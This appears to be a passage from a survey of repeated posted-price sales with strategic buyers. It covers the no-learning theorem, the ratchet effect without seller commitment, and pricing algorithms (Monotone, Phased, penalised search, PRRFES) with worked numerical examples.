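The seller in the lower bound starts with no information about the buyer, but economists had reached a similar conclusion about a seller who knows how likely each valuation is. If the valuation stays fixed and the buyer and seller are equally patient, the seller can do no better over the whole game than to repeat the best price for a single sale. Laffont and Tirole (1988) report this as a main result of work on long-term contracts from 1983 and 1984. Zuo calls the result "false dynamics", a name taken from a textbook, and *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls it the No Learning Theorem.

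The proof uses the same conversion to a single sale, except that every round is now equally likely. The one-shot mechanism's revenue equals the dynamic policy's average revenue per round, and by Myerson's theorem it cannot exceed the revenue from the best posted price.

An example from Albert and colleagues has three equally likely valuations: 8, 35 and 96. The best single price is 96, which a third of buyers accept, so it earns 32 per round on average, or 64 over two rounds. If the seller lowers the price to 35 after a refusal, it can sell to the buyer with a valuation of 35. But the buyer with a valuation of 96 will then refuse too, because waiting gives it a surplus of 61 and accepting 96 gives it nothing. To keep this buyer from waiting, the seller would have to charge it no more than 65.5 in each round, which brings in 131 instead of 192. The seller therefore loses 61 from the top buyer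 to gain 35 from the middle one. As the two are equally likely, expected revenue falls from 64 to about 55.

The result depends on the buyer's valuation staying the same. Laffont and Tirole also describe a case in which the agent's private information is drawn afresh in each period. The principal can then get the ideal outcome in every period except the first, because the agent, when signing the contract, knows its current circumstances but no more than the principal about later ones. In a sale, the seller could in principle charge the buyer up front for later units, based on their expected value to the buyer. This would not let the seller avoid the bound of Amin and colleagues, because their seller does not know the distribution of valuations and their worst case is a buyer whose valuation never changes.

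### When a leader does profit from learning

Albert and colleagues ask whether the theorem extends to Stackelberg games in general when the follower has private information. They keep the follower fully strategic and as patient as the leader, and they assume the leader knows the probability of each follower type. They find that the theorem does not hold in general and that pricing is an exception.

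The first example keeps the valuations of 8, 35 and 96 but limits the seller to prices of 22, 40 or 61. The best static strategy is a lottery that sets a price of 22 with probability 2/3 and 61 with probability 1/3. The buyer has to accept or refuse before the draw, so it faces an expected price of 35, and the seller earns 23⅓ per round. Over two rounds, the seller can do better by charging 61 first, keeping that price if the buyer accepts, and switching to the lottery if it refuses. The buyer with a valuation of 96 accepts the price of 61, because refusing would lose it a surplus of 35 in the first round and gain it only 26 in the second. The buyer with a valuation of 35 refuses and then accepts the lottery, whose expected price is 35. The seller's average revenue rises to 26⅙ per round.

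Learning raises the seller's revenue here because the top buyer has a surplus to lose. When 96 is on the list, that buyer loses nothing by refusing it, because accepting leaves no surplus. But the restricted seller still earns less than the 32 it could have earned by charging 96 every time. Learning improves only on the best fixed price in the restricted list, which earns less than 96 would.

Their more general result gives a condition under which the leader can always profit from learning if the game is long enough. When the leader plays her best static strategy, some group of follower types must respond differently from all the other types, and a different static strategy must be best against that group alone. She can then repeat the original strategy until the last round and switch to the one that is best against the group only if the follower has responded like a member throughout. A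 follower outside the group who wanted the switch would have to give a response it dislikes in every earlier round, for a gain in only one. Pricing fails the condition because the best static price always leaves some type of buyer indifferent between buying and refusing, and that type loses nothing by giving either response.

The condition usually holds in games with random payoffs. Albert and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of actions and under mild assumptions about how the payoffs are drawn, the probability that it fails shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of follower types. They also sampled 100 random games of each size. When each player had five actions, the condition held in 40 games with two follower types and in 71 with five. When the follower had 15 actions, it held in 73 and 98 games, respectively.

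A random payoff matrix is not much like a market, though. Buyers all prefer lower prices, which makes one type want to pass for another. The finding is a reason not to apply the theorem to, say, security patrols or employment contracts, but it offers little help to a seller of a single good. The leader's gain is also an average over types whose probabilities she knows. Albert and colleagues contrast this with work by Balseiro, Kim and Russo, who found that a static mechanism is optimal for a principal who wants the best worst-case guarantee.

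### A follower with a limited budget for lying

The lower bound allows the buyer to tell any profitable lie. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader–follower game in which the follower can manipulate only to a limited extent. The game has quadratic costs and involves no sale, so the results apply to pricing only by analogy.

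The follower has a private type, a number ζ. In each round the leader announces her current estimate z_t of this number and a rule for how she will react to the follower's action, then sees the action with some random noise added. The follower's best response for the current round would reveal ζ apart from the noise, but it may add a deviation m_t. Leaving out a constant, the follower's cost in each round is

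D·m_t² + q·(z_t − z\*)²,

where D and q are positive constants and z\* is the estimate the follower would like the leader to have. Unless ζ is zero, z\* differs from ζ, so the follower always has some reason to mislead. The manipulation budget C_T limits the expected total of D·m_t² over the game.

Güçlü and colleagues prove that the leader's worst-case regret, relative to what she could achieve if she knew ζ, grows as

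max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

The log T term comes from noise: after t honest observations, the squared error of the best estimate is about 1/t, and over T rounds these errors add up to about log T. A manipulation budget smaller than log T does not change the growth rate. With a total budget of √T, regret grows as √T. With a fixed budget per round, regret grows in proportion to T, as it does when the buyer does not discount.

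The lower bound again rests on imitation. The argument uses two types, ζ₀ and ζ₁, a small distance d apart, with ζ₁ slightly closer to the estimate that type ζ₀ would like the leader to have. If the leader had very low regret against both, she would have to estimate both accurately. Type ζ₀ could then add a constant to its actions so that they matched those of type ζ₁. The leader would see the same data as if she faced ζ₁, and her estimate would settle there. Imitation adds about T·d² in total to one part of the follower's cost and reduces the other part by about T·d. For small d the reduction is larger, so a rational follower of type ζ₀ would imitate ζ₁, which contradicts the assumption that the leader estimates ζ₀ accurately. Setting d in proportion to √(min{C_T, T}/T) keeps the imitation within the budget and gives the stated bound.

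A simple rule matches this rate without knowing the budget. The leader corrects each observation for the known effect of her own estimate, averages all the corrected observations so far, and keeps the result within the range of possible types. A single deviation then has little effect on late estimates.

Manipulation can even help the leader. In one example, she bases her estimate on the latest observation alone and does not rescale it, so on average the estimate is only 0.46 times the true type. The follower would like it to be three times the true type and pushes it upward, which at first brings it closer to the truth. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the average estimate rises to 0.476 times the true type. By the paper's formula, this lowers the leader's regret by only about 0.3% compared with no manipulation, while a budget of 0.01 raises it by about 6%. The leader could also have removed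 the bias herself by rescaling the observation. With a different value of one cost parameter, manipulation hurts her from the start.

### How far the bound depends on its assumptions

The proof by Amin and colleagues assumes a buyer who finds the best possible plan, but the result weakens only slightly if the buyer is somewhat careless. In the earlier example with valuations of 1/2 and 1 and no discounting, if the high buyer settles for a plan that earns up to η less over the whole game than the best one, the rent the seller must leave it falls by at most η. Balancing the two losses as before then gives a bound of T/4 − η/2. If the buyer gives up 100 over 1,000 rounds, the guaranteed loss falls from 250 to 200. The bound disappears only when the buyer forgoes about half a unit per round, as a myopic buyer might. Güçlü and colleagues find a similar result in their model. When the budget grows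 in proportion to T, the leader's regret still grows linearly even if the follower falls short of its best plan by a small constant amount in every round.

The bound also concerns the worst valuation, and the seller loses far less to some buyers, such as one with a valuation of 0.01, who can never cost more than 0.01 per round. But the averaging argument shows that, for any distribution of valuations, average strategic regret is at least T_γ times the gap between the mean valuation and the revenue from the best static price. When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap is 1/4. When they are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the best static price is 0.8, every buyer accepts it, and the gap is only 0.1. A seller who already has a good idea of the valuation has less left to learn and less revenue at stake.

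The buyer must also be free to walk away. Zuo points out that a seller could otherwise make unlimited profits by lending to a less patient buyer. The seller would pay the buyer $1 in the first round and demand just under 1/γ^(T−1) dollars in the last. With γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, the repayment would be nearly $34,000, and the buyer would still agree to it at the outset. The seller's profit comes from the difference in patience, not from learning. In the posted-price game, the buyer can refuse any offer, so it would default on the loan.

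Finally, the proof requires the buyer to know the algorithm, but only to ensure that no buyer could gain by copying another's plan. A buyer who had no idea how prices respond might miss such a gain. In practice a buyer may not need to know much, since holding out for a low price works against any algorithm with low hindsight regret. Nedelec and colleagues add that a seller may have to commit to a type of mechanism for contractual reasons. They argue that a large advertising buyer that knows this can exploit it, which almost reverses the usual asymmetry between a seller who plans ahead and buyers who do not.

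The seller needs its commitment even to repeat the best static price. Each time the buyer accepts, the seller learns that the buyer's valuation is at least that high, and it must still not raise the price.

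## When the seller cannot commit to its pricing rule

A seller that cannot commit to its pricing rule has no reason to lower the price for a buyer who has already accepted a high one. A buyer who foresees this hides a high valuation to avoid higher prices later. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

The idea comes from central planning. A planner who sees a factory exceed its quota sets a higher quota the next year, so the manager avoids exceeding it by much. Martin Weitzman modelled this "ratchet principle" in 1980. In 1985 Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed a planner who does not know how productive a firm is and revises its incentive scheme after seeing its output. Regulation creates the same problem because a company that reveals low costs can expect a tighter price limit. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole applied the reasoning to repeated sales in 1988, with the buyer's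 valuation in place of the firm's productivity.

### A two-round example

Suppose the buyer's valuation is 1 or 3, with equal probability, and there are two rounds. The buyer's discount factor is 0.8, and the seller does not discount. Against a naive buyer, the seller opens at 3. It keeps that price after an acceptance and drops to 1 after a refusal, so it earns 6 or 1, an average of 3.5. A strategic buyer with a valuation of 3 would refuse the first offer and buy at 1. If the seller can commit, it can prevent this by fixing the price at 3 for both rounds, which earns 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.

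Without commitment, the seller has to consider what it will want to do in the second round. The buyer then has no later prices to protect and accepts any price up to its valuation. If the first answer has revealed the valuation, the second price will therefore be 3 after an acceptance and 1 after a refusal. A buyer with a valuation of 3 who accepts a first price of p gets 3 − p now and nothing later. If it refuses, it gets a surplus of 2 in the second round, which is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to it in the first. It accepts only if

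3 − p ≥ 1.6, or p ≤ 1.4.

A buyer with a valuation of 1 refuses 1.4, so this price separates the two. The seller earns 1.4 + 3 = 4.4 from the high buyer and 1 from the low buyer, an average of 2.7.

The other opening prices earn less. At an opening price of 1, both types of buyer accept, so the seller learns nothing. Its best second price is then 3, which half of buyers accept, so it earns 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on average.

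At an opening price above 1.4, the high buyer cannot always accept. If it did, the seller would infer from a refusal that the valuation was low and cut the price to 1, so the high buyer would do better to refuse. It cannot always refuse either, because the seller would then learn nothing from a refusal and would ask for 3 in the second round. The high buyer therefore has to randomise, refusing half the time, so that one refusal in three comes from a high buyer and the seller is as willing to ask for 3 as for 1. The seller's best opening price in this range is 3, which earns it only 2.25.

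| Seller and buyer | First price | After acceptance | After refusal | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Strategic buyer, committed seller | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Strategic buyer, no commitment, separating price | 1.4 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Strategic buyer, no commitment, low opening price | 1 | 3 | (no refusals) | 2.5 |
| Strategic buyer, no commitment, high opening price | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |

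A seller who could not see the first answer would charge 3 in both rounds and earn 3. Being able to learn therefore lowers the uncommitted seller's earnings by 0.3.

For other discount factors, the separating price is 3 − 2γ and the average revenue is 3.5 − γ, which is more than the 3 from a fixed price if γ is below 0.5. Being able to commit still does the seller no harm, because a committed seller could announce the same separating plan.

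### Prices based on purchase history

An online shop can run this scheme with a cookie, a small file that identifies a returning browser. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas survey research on this practice, known as behaviour-based price discrimination, in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (2005). In *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2001, final version 2005), Acquisti and Varian examine when it is profitable. Customers in their model visit twice and do not discount future payoffs. A customer can hide a high valuation by refusing the first offer, or by deleting the cookie and returning as an apparently new customer.

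If valuations stay constant and the shop can commit to its pricing rule, it gains nothing by basing prices on strategic customers' purchase history, as the false-dynamics result implies. Such pricing can be profitable if some customers are naive, but the shop may need many of them. Suppose half of customers value the good at 3 and half at 1, and the shop charges 3 first and offers 1 to anyone who refuses. This earns more than a fixed price only if more than 80% of customers are naive, according to Acquisti and Varian's formula.

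They were puzzled that supermarkets, airlines and online shops nevertheless spent millions tracking customers. Their main explanation is that a shop can serve a customer better once it knows them, for instance with one-click checkout or personal recommendations. This makes the second purchase worth more than the first, by an amount that varies from customer to customer.

Suppose half of customers value a first purchase at 3 and half at 2. One-click checkout raises the value of a second purchase to 5 for the first group but leaves it at 2 for the second. Selling twice to everyone earns 4 per customer, as does selling twice to the first group alone. But if the shop sells once to everyone at 2 and then sells again at 5 to those who value the service, it earns 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. In general, using purchase history pays when

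v_L1 > π·v_H1 and π·v_H2 > v_L2,

where v_H and v_L are the valuations of high-value and low-value customers, 1 and 2 stand for the first and second purchase, and π is the share of high-value customers. The first condition makes it worthwhile to sell the first unit to everyone, and the second makes it worthwhile to sell the next unit only to high-value customers. A service that adds the same amount for everyone cannot satisfy both.

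The shop can collect the 4.5 in two ways. It can charge 2 on the first visit and 5 on the second. Or it can charge 3 on the first visit, then 4 to customers who bought and 2 to those who did not. High-value customers get a total surplus of 1 under either plan.

Starting low fails if customers can delete their cookies, because a high-value customer would buy twice at the introductory price of 2, without the service, for a surplus of 2. If the shop cannot commit to its prices, starting high fails too. A customer who accepted 3 would reveal that the next purchase was worth 5 to them, and the shop would then charge 5 instead of the promised 4. So a shop that cannot commit cannot profit from purchase histories when its customers can shop anonymously, even with the better service.

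The pattern changes when many identical shops compete to offer such services. Acquisti and Varian find that the shops never all settle on a flat price. They sell below cost to new customers and above cost to returning ones, who would lose the service if they switched.

### Why longer relationships are worse for the seller

With a third round, the separating price in the first example stops working. A high buyer who reveals itself in the first round now gives up two later purchases at 1, which are worth 2 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 2.88 to it, so it would accept only a first price of 0.12 or less. But the low buyer would accept that price too and then refuse to pay 3 later, so the seller would learn nothing from an acceptance. Whatever the two valuations are, an opening price can fully separate the buyers only if γ + γ² + … over the remaining rounds is less than 1. In a very long game, this means γ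 must be below about 0.5.

Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, study sales over many rounds. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the seller updates its beliefs by the laws of probability, and each side's plan remains its best choice after every possible history. Buyers therefore believe a seller's promise only if the seller will want to keep it when the time comes. They report that Hart and Tirole, for two possible valuations, and Klaus Schmidt, for any finite number, had already found that the seller charges the lowest possible valuation in all but the last few rounds. This holds in every equilibrium of a game with a fixed number of rounds.

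Their example is a fishmonger who sells one fish a day to the same customer, whose valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither side discounts the future. Over two days, a fishmonger who can commit charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 in total on average. Without commitment, the fishmonger would want to cut the price to 0.25 after a refusal, so a customer with a valuation between 0.5 and 0.75 would wait for the cut.

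In equilibrium, the fishmonger opens at 0.3. Customers with valuations above 0.6 accept and face a price of 0.6 the next day, while the rest refuse and are offered 0.3 again. A customer with a valuation of exactly 0.6 gets a surplus of 0.3 either way. The fishmonger earns 0.45 over the two days, 10% less than with commitment. But over n days, the fishmonger earns n/4 with commitment, while without it, revenue stays below a fixed amount however large n is.

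Devanur and colleagues then let the seller promise only that it will never raise the price after a purchase. Over two days this changes nothing, and revenue is still 0.45. Over n days revenue grows roughly as √(n/2). By their formulas, a seller with 1,000 days earns about 21, compared with 250 under full commitment. The opening price is about 0.04, yet only customers with valuations above about 0.98 accept it. The others no longer expect buying to raise the price, but they still expect refusing to lower it.

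This resembles a problem Ronald Coase described in 1972. A monopolist selling a durable good competes with its own future discounts, because customers who expect a price cut will wait for it. Devanur and colleagues prove that any cutoff equilibrium in bargaining over a single item has a counterpart in infinitely repeated sales where the seller promises not to raise prices. When both sides have a discount factor of 0.99, the counterpart of Coase's outcome earns the seller about 4.5, compared with 25 under full commitment. If the seller could also commit to lowering the price by a fixed rule after each refusal, it would earn about 69% of the full-commitment amount when both sides are very patient.

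### Is the worst equilibrium the likely one?

In endless games without commitment, the worst outcome for the seller is a no-learning equilibrium, which exists when γ is at least 0.5. In this equilibrium, the seller always charges the lowest possible valuation, even if that is zero. Every buyer refuses a higher price, because accepting one would lead to prohibitively high prices afterwards. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017) show in *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers* that, with one buyer, almost any revenue is possible in some equilibrium. But only the zero-revenue equilibrium meets the conditions they add to rule out implausible behaviour.

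Patel and colleagues dispute this choice of equilibrium. If there is any chance that the buyer is naive and has a positive valuation, the seller can earn something by charging a positive price, so giving the good away for ever is no longer its best plan. In their example, the valuation is 1, 10 or 20 with equal probability, γ is 2/3 for both sides, and almost all buyers are strategic. The seller opens at a price of 2, then charges 10 for ever if the buyer accepts and 1 for ever if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a valuation of 20 gets 38 either way, and in this equilibrium it accepts. The seller earns about 8.7, compared with 3 in the no-learning equilibrium and 20 with commitment.

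The same plans form an equilibrium even with no naive buyers. Immorlica and colleagues' conditions exclude this equilibrium because the seller charges 10 to a buyer it knows would value the good at 20. Patel and colleagues reply that this price is sensible if the buyer will refuse anything higher. They also prove a revenue guarantee for equilibria that share two properties with their example, but the guarantee weakens as buyers become more patient. For smoothly distributed valuations, the guaranteed share of the committed revenue from strategic buyers is γ(1 − γ), which is 22% in the example but only about 1% at γ = 0.99.

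Over short periods, having some naive buyers can leave the seller worse off than having none. In the fishmonger's two-day game, revenue is about 0.57 if all customers are naive and 0.45 if all are strategic, but it falls to its lowest, about 0.44, when roughly 37% are naive. With this mix, a refusal might come from a naive customer with a very low valuation, so the fishmonger is more inclined to cut the price. This makes bluffing more attractive to strategic customers, and the fishmonger has to open at about 0.27 instead of 0.3. The effect disappears if the seller can commit to its pricing rule.

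### Several buyers and one price

The collapse in revenue also depends on having only one buyer. Immorlica and colleagues study a seller who posts the same price to several strategic buyers competing for one unit per round. They construct an equilibrium in which the price starts low and rises gradually, as in an ascending auction. The seller learns which buyers have high valuations and then sells to them at a higher price. Without committing to a pricing rule, it earns at least a constant fraction of the revenue from the best single-round auction.

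*Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers* also considers a case where buyers do not compete because there are enough units for everyone. The seller can still earn a constant fraction if it must charge everyone the same price. If it can set a different price for each buyer, revenue becomes trivial again in any equilibrium with a sufficiently natural structure. With a common price, the seller is less able to use what a buyer's purchase reveals against that buyer, so buyers are more willing to buy.

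Bidder-specific floors on advertising exchanges let a publisher charge more to a bidder known to have a high valuation, but they also give that bidder more reason to hide that valuation. Google's former ban on such floors imposed something like the common price in this model.

A patient seller may do even better in an auction. Larionov (2023) finds an equilibrium in which a seller without commitment extracts nearly all the surplus from several colluding buyers, even though the seller can set only reserve prices and must publish the bids. The result does not establish that competing buyers would settle on this equilibrium.

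### What could make a promise credible

Acquisti and Varian suggest that sellers post prices publicly, as supermarkets and online shops commonly do. Everyone can see the price, so a shop cannot quietly raise it for one customer. The shop can still send personal coupons, which is useful, but a customer who expects a coupon after not buying still has a reason to wait.

Contracts have the same limitation. Devanur and colleagues note that one- and two-year contracts with internet and telephone companies guarantee against price rises. Guarantees against price cuts are rare, and they explain that these would be hard to enforce because, when the price is above the buyer's valuation, a cut benefits both sides and neither would want to hold the other to the agreement. The fixed price of 3 in the two-round example depends on a guarantee against cuts. In the 1,000-round case, a promise not to raise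 prices recovers only a small part of the lost revenue.

A published algorithm could cover price cuts as well as rises, but buyers would need to know that the seller was using it. Each buyer sees only its own offers and cannot easily tell whether a price followed from the announced rule. An auditor with access to the code and the transaction records could check. These models include no auditor and assume either that the seller can keep certain promises or that it cannot, so they provide no estimate of how much an audit would be worth or how reliable it would have to be.

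Reputation can discourage price cuts without an outside enforcer. Devanur and colleagues adapt a 1989 result by Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere to a seller that promises not to raise prices after a purchase. The seller opens near 0.5 and lowers the price extremely slowly, so most buyers with valuations above 0.5 see no point in waiting. If it cuts the price faster, buyers expect more cuts and hold out for the very low prices of Coase's outcome. When offers are frequent enough, this threat keeps the seller to its slow schedule and lets it earn almost as much as with full commitment. But the same theorem allows equilibria in which the seller earns almost nothing, so a seller that relies on reputation needs buyers to believe from the start that it will keep to the slow schedule.

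## Learning slowly so that deception costs more than it gains

A seller that can commit to a pricing rule can choose one that reacts slowly. A buyer who lies by refusing a good offer loses surplus immediately but gains only when the price falls. If the seller delays the price cut long enough, or requires enough refusals before making one, a buyer who discounts the future does better to answer truthfully.

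In the earlier example with two trials of 50 rounds, first at 0.8 and then at 0.2, the cheapest lie for a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 was to accept only 12 of the offers at 0.8. A buyer who discounts should accept the first 12 and refuse the other 38, because later sacrifices weigh less. Each refusal costs it 0.1, and from round 101 onwards it pays 0.6 less per round. Discounted to the first round, the two sides of the account are

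cost = 0.1 · (γ^12 + … + γ^49) = 0.1 · (γ^12 − γ^50)/(1 − γ)

gain = 0.6 · (γ^100 + … + γ^999) ≈ 0.6 · γ^100/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Cost of the lie | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.10 | 3.98 |
| 0.97 | 1.59 | 0.95 |

Lying is profitable for the buyer at γ = 0.98 but not at 0.97, and the break-even point is about 0.9745. The seller can raise this point by delaying its switch to the better price. Suppose it charges 0.2 for 32 more rounds after the trials, whatever the buyer has answered, and then switches. For a buyer with γ = 0.98, the gain from lying shrinks to 2.08, just below the cost, so the buyer tells the truth. The delay costs the seller 0.6 in each of the 32 rounds, so it earns about 751. Without the delay, it would earn 770 from an honest buyer but only 199.6 from one who lies.

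### Lowering the price in small steps

The first algorithm with a guarantee against strategic buyers was Monotone, which Amin and colleagues designed for a buyer with a fixed valuation. The seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by β, a number slightly below 1, after each refusal. After an acceptance, the seller keeps the price the same. A buyer that wants a low price therefore has to refuse many times in a row, and once it starts buying it has no reason to stop.

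To decide when to start, the buyer compares accepting the current price p with waiting one more round. Waiting costs it v − p now and lowers every later price by (1 − β)·p. It accepts as soon as

v − p ≥ (1 − β) · p · (γ + γ² + …),

which means p ≤ v / (1 + (1 − β)·γ/(1 − γ)) in a long game. Smaller steps bring this threshold closer to the valuation, but the price then takes longer to get there. Amin and colleagues set β = √T/(1 + √T), a cut of about 3% per refusal when T is 1,000. For a valuation of 0.8, the rule gives the following results.

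| Buyer | Refusals | Price paid afterwards | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 8 | 0.78 | 773 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.9 | 15 | 0.63 | 617 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.99 | 52 | 0.20 | 188 |

The seller can use this β without knowing γ, and its strategic regret is O(T_γ√T), meaning at most a constant times T_γ√T. The guarantee is weak in short games. For the buyer with γ = 0.9, the theorem limits the loss to about 1,024, which is more than the 800 at stake, although the actual loss is only about 183.

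A seller who knows γ can choose the size of its price cuts better. Mohri and Muñoz Medina set β = 1 − 1/√(T·T_γ), which reduces regret to O(√(T_γ·T) + √T). Each cut is then only 0.3% against the buyer with γ = 0.99. The buyer refuses 157 times and then pays 0.61, so revenue rises from 188 to about 513.

They also prove that no choice of steps can do much better. Any rule that lowers the price until the first acceptance and then holds it loses at least about √T/4 on some buyer, even a truthful one. With steps of size s, the price may take on the order of 1/s refusals to come down, and afterwards the seller may miss the valuation by up to s in each of T rounds. The sum of 1/s and sT is smallest when s is 1/√T, which makes it of order √T.

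### Exploration that makes lying expensive

Monotone is designed for a buyer whose valuation never changes. For a buyer whose valuation varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues propose Phased, which runs in phases of 2 rounds, then 4, then 8, and so on. In each phase, the seller first offers every price on a fixed list for the same number of rounds. For the rest of the phase, it posts the price that earned the most in those trials. In a phase of n rounds, the seller tries each price for n^α rounds, where it chooses α between 0 and 1, unless the phase is too short for that many.

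The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because its answers then do not affect later prices. During the trials, it has to keep lying long enough to change the result. With α = 1/2, each price gets 32 rounds in a phase of 1,024 and 1,024 rounds in a phase of about a million. An ordinary bandit algorithm explores only until its estimates are accurate. Phased explores for longer, so a lying buyer has to give up more surplus before it can benefit.

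The strategic regret is Õ(T^α + T_γ^(1/α)), where the tilde omits logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of the trials, and the second bounds the damage from lies in the early phases, which are too short to deter the buyer. Suppose T is a million and the buyer's horizon, T_γ, is 100 rounds. With α = 1/2 the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000, and with α = 2/3 they are 10,000 and 1,000. The best compromise is α ≈ 0.58, where both are about 2,900, but the seller has to know the buyer's horizon to find it.

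The constants are large, however. They grow with the square of the number of prices and with a power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in revenue per round between the best price and the second-best price. For α = 1/2 and Δ = 0.05, one of these factors is 160,000, so the guarantee is informative only for extremely long games.

Phased also requires demand to change smoothly with the price. A buyer hardly cares whether it pays 0.50 or 0.51, so it loses almost nothing by misreporting its response to either price. But if demand dropped sharply between the two, the difference would matter a great deal to the seller.

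### Making a refusal last

For a fixed valuation, the natural alternative to small steps is binary search. The seller posts the midpoint of the range that could contain the valuation and discards half the range after each answer. This works well with a truthful buyer, but a single lie can ruin it. If a buyer with a valuation of 0.8 refuses the first price of 0.5, the seller never posts a price above 0.5 again.

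Mohri and Muñoz Medina start from a different search, which Kleinberg and Leighton used to reach a loss of order log log T against truthful buyers. Because a refusal loses a whole sale, while an acceptance at a slightly low price loses little, the seller approaches the valuation from below, in steps that start at 1/2 and shrink to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. For a valuation of 0.8, the seller offers 0.5, which the buyer accepts, and then 1, which the buyer refuses. The seller goes back to 0.5 and climbs by 1/4, then goes back to 0.75 and climbs by 1/16. Each phase uses one step size and ends with one refusal, and a game of a million rounds has only about six phases.

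To deter lies, the seller repeats every refused price for r rounds in total before it moves on. A buyer who refuses a good price then has to go without the good for r rounds. Let δ be the most by which the price could later fall below the refused price p. The refusal costs the buyer v − p at once, and whatever it gains starts r rounds later and is worth at most (v − p + δ)·γ^r/(1 − γ). Rearranging these terms gives the form of the condition in Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*. If γ^r is less than 1 − γ, the buyer lies only if

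v − p < δ · γ^r / (1 − γ − γ^r).

For γ = 0.9 and r = 29, the factor that multiplies δ is about 0.89, so the buyer refuses a price below its valuation only if the gap between them is less than 0.89 times the possible price cut. More penalty rounds narrow this range further.

In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's algorithm, the search never returns to prices above one that the buyer refused, so a successful lie costs the seller money in every later round. The penalty must be long enough to make such lies negligible over the whole game, so its length grows with log T. With γ = 0.9, their formula gives 67 rounds for a game of 1,000 rounds and 132 for a game of a million. For a fixed γ above 1/2, regret is O(log T log log T). If γ may vary, the bound gains a factor T_γ, and the seller needs to know an upper limit on γ. When γ is at most 1/2, no penalty is needed and regret is O(log log T).

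In the paper's simulations, this algorithm had far lower regret than Monotone, even when neither algorithm was given γ and the penalty was set to log T rounds. The simulated buyers could lie only by imitating a buyer with a lower fixed valuation, whereas the theory allows a wider range of lies.

### Consistent prices and an unknown end date

Both Monotone and the penalised search use T to set their parameters, but a publisher rarely knows how many more times an advertiser will return. The 2017 paper *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* examines what a seller can do without this knowledge.

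For a buyer with a fixed valuation, Mohri and Muñoz Medina call a pricing algorithm consistent if it never goes below a price that the buyer has accepted or above one that the buyer has refused. Binary search is one example. If the seller does not know T, every consistent algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to T for some buyer, even with penalty rounds. Drutsa extends this result to every pattern of discounting and traces it to algorithms that can lower the price twice.

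Binary search that offers each refused price for 29 rounds illustrates the argument. Let γ be 0.9 and the buyer's valuation 0.5005. If the buyer accepts the first price of 0.5, it will never see a lower one, so its surplus is at most 0.0005 per round, or 0.005 in total after discounting. If it refuses 0.5 and then 0.25, it goes without the good for 58 rounds, but no later price can exceed 0.25. Its discounted surplus from those later rounds is at least 0.0055, so lying is better. The seller then loses at least 0.0005 in every round, and in practice far more, because the price stays low. A seller who knew T could lengthen the penalties until lying was profitable only for buyers with valuations within about 1/T of a price. If the seller doesn't know T, the range of valuations at which lying is profitable stays the same size as the game gets longer.

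The solution is to let the seller try refused prices again. The 2017 algorithm, PRRFES, climbs in shrinking steps like the fast search and repeats each refused price for r rounds. It then posts the last accepted price for a block of rounds in which answers have no effect on later prices. These blocks last 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 rounds, and so on. The next climb starts from the last accepted price and can go above the price the buyer refused. If the refusal was a lie, the price eventually rises past the refused price.

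Since lies no longer do permanent damage, the penalty does not have to grow with T. For γ = 0.9, r = 29 is enough for a game of any length. Drutsa's version of the bound is

strategic regret ≤ (r·v + 4) · (log₂ log₂ T + 2)

for this choice of r. With a valuation of 0.8, the limit is about 145 over 1,000 rounds and 172 over a million, where the revenue at stake is 800,000. For a fixed γ, no algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth than log log T, since the same rate is unavoidable even with truthful buyers. Drutsa (2020), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, obtains the same rate for reserve prices with several bidders.

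A seller may still dislike returning to refused prices, which can confuse buyers. Drutsa also constructs an algorithm that never lowers a price. It starts at zero and takes acceptance of the current price as agreement to the next, higher one. A buyer whose valuation lies between the two refuses the current price to stop it from rising. After r refusals, the seller holds the price for a long block of rounds in which the buyer's answers do not affect it, and the buyer buys throughout. Refusing can delay a price rise but never lowers the price, so the lie against binary search does not work. Regret is again of order log log T.

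This scheme relies on buyers being strategic. A truthful buyer accepts every price up to its valuation, which pushes the price above its valuation, and since the price never falls, the seller makes no more sales. The scheme also requires buyers with a γ above about 0.618, because a less patient buyer will not give up a purchase today to avoid a price rise tomorrow. *Weakly Consistent Optimal Pricing Algorithms in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyer* (Drutsa, 2018) shows that never lowering the price is nearly necessary for low regret if prices must be weakly consistent, a slightly looser requirement that lets the seller repeat a price before acting on the buyer's answer.

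### Delaying the use of every answer

The algorithms so far each have their own way of making lies unprofitable. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, offer a general method. The seller takes a learning algorithm and delays its feedback, so that no answer influences a price until D rounds later. If

D = ⌈T_γ · log(T_γ/ε)⌉,

where T_γ stands for 1/(1 − γ), the logarithm is natural and the brackets mean rounding up, the buyer never gives up more than ε in any round in order to mislead the seller.

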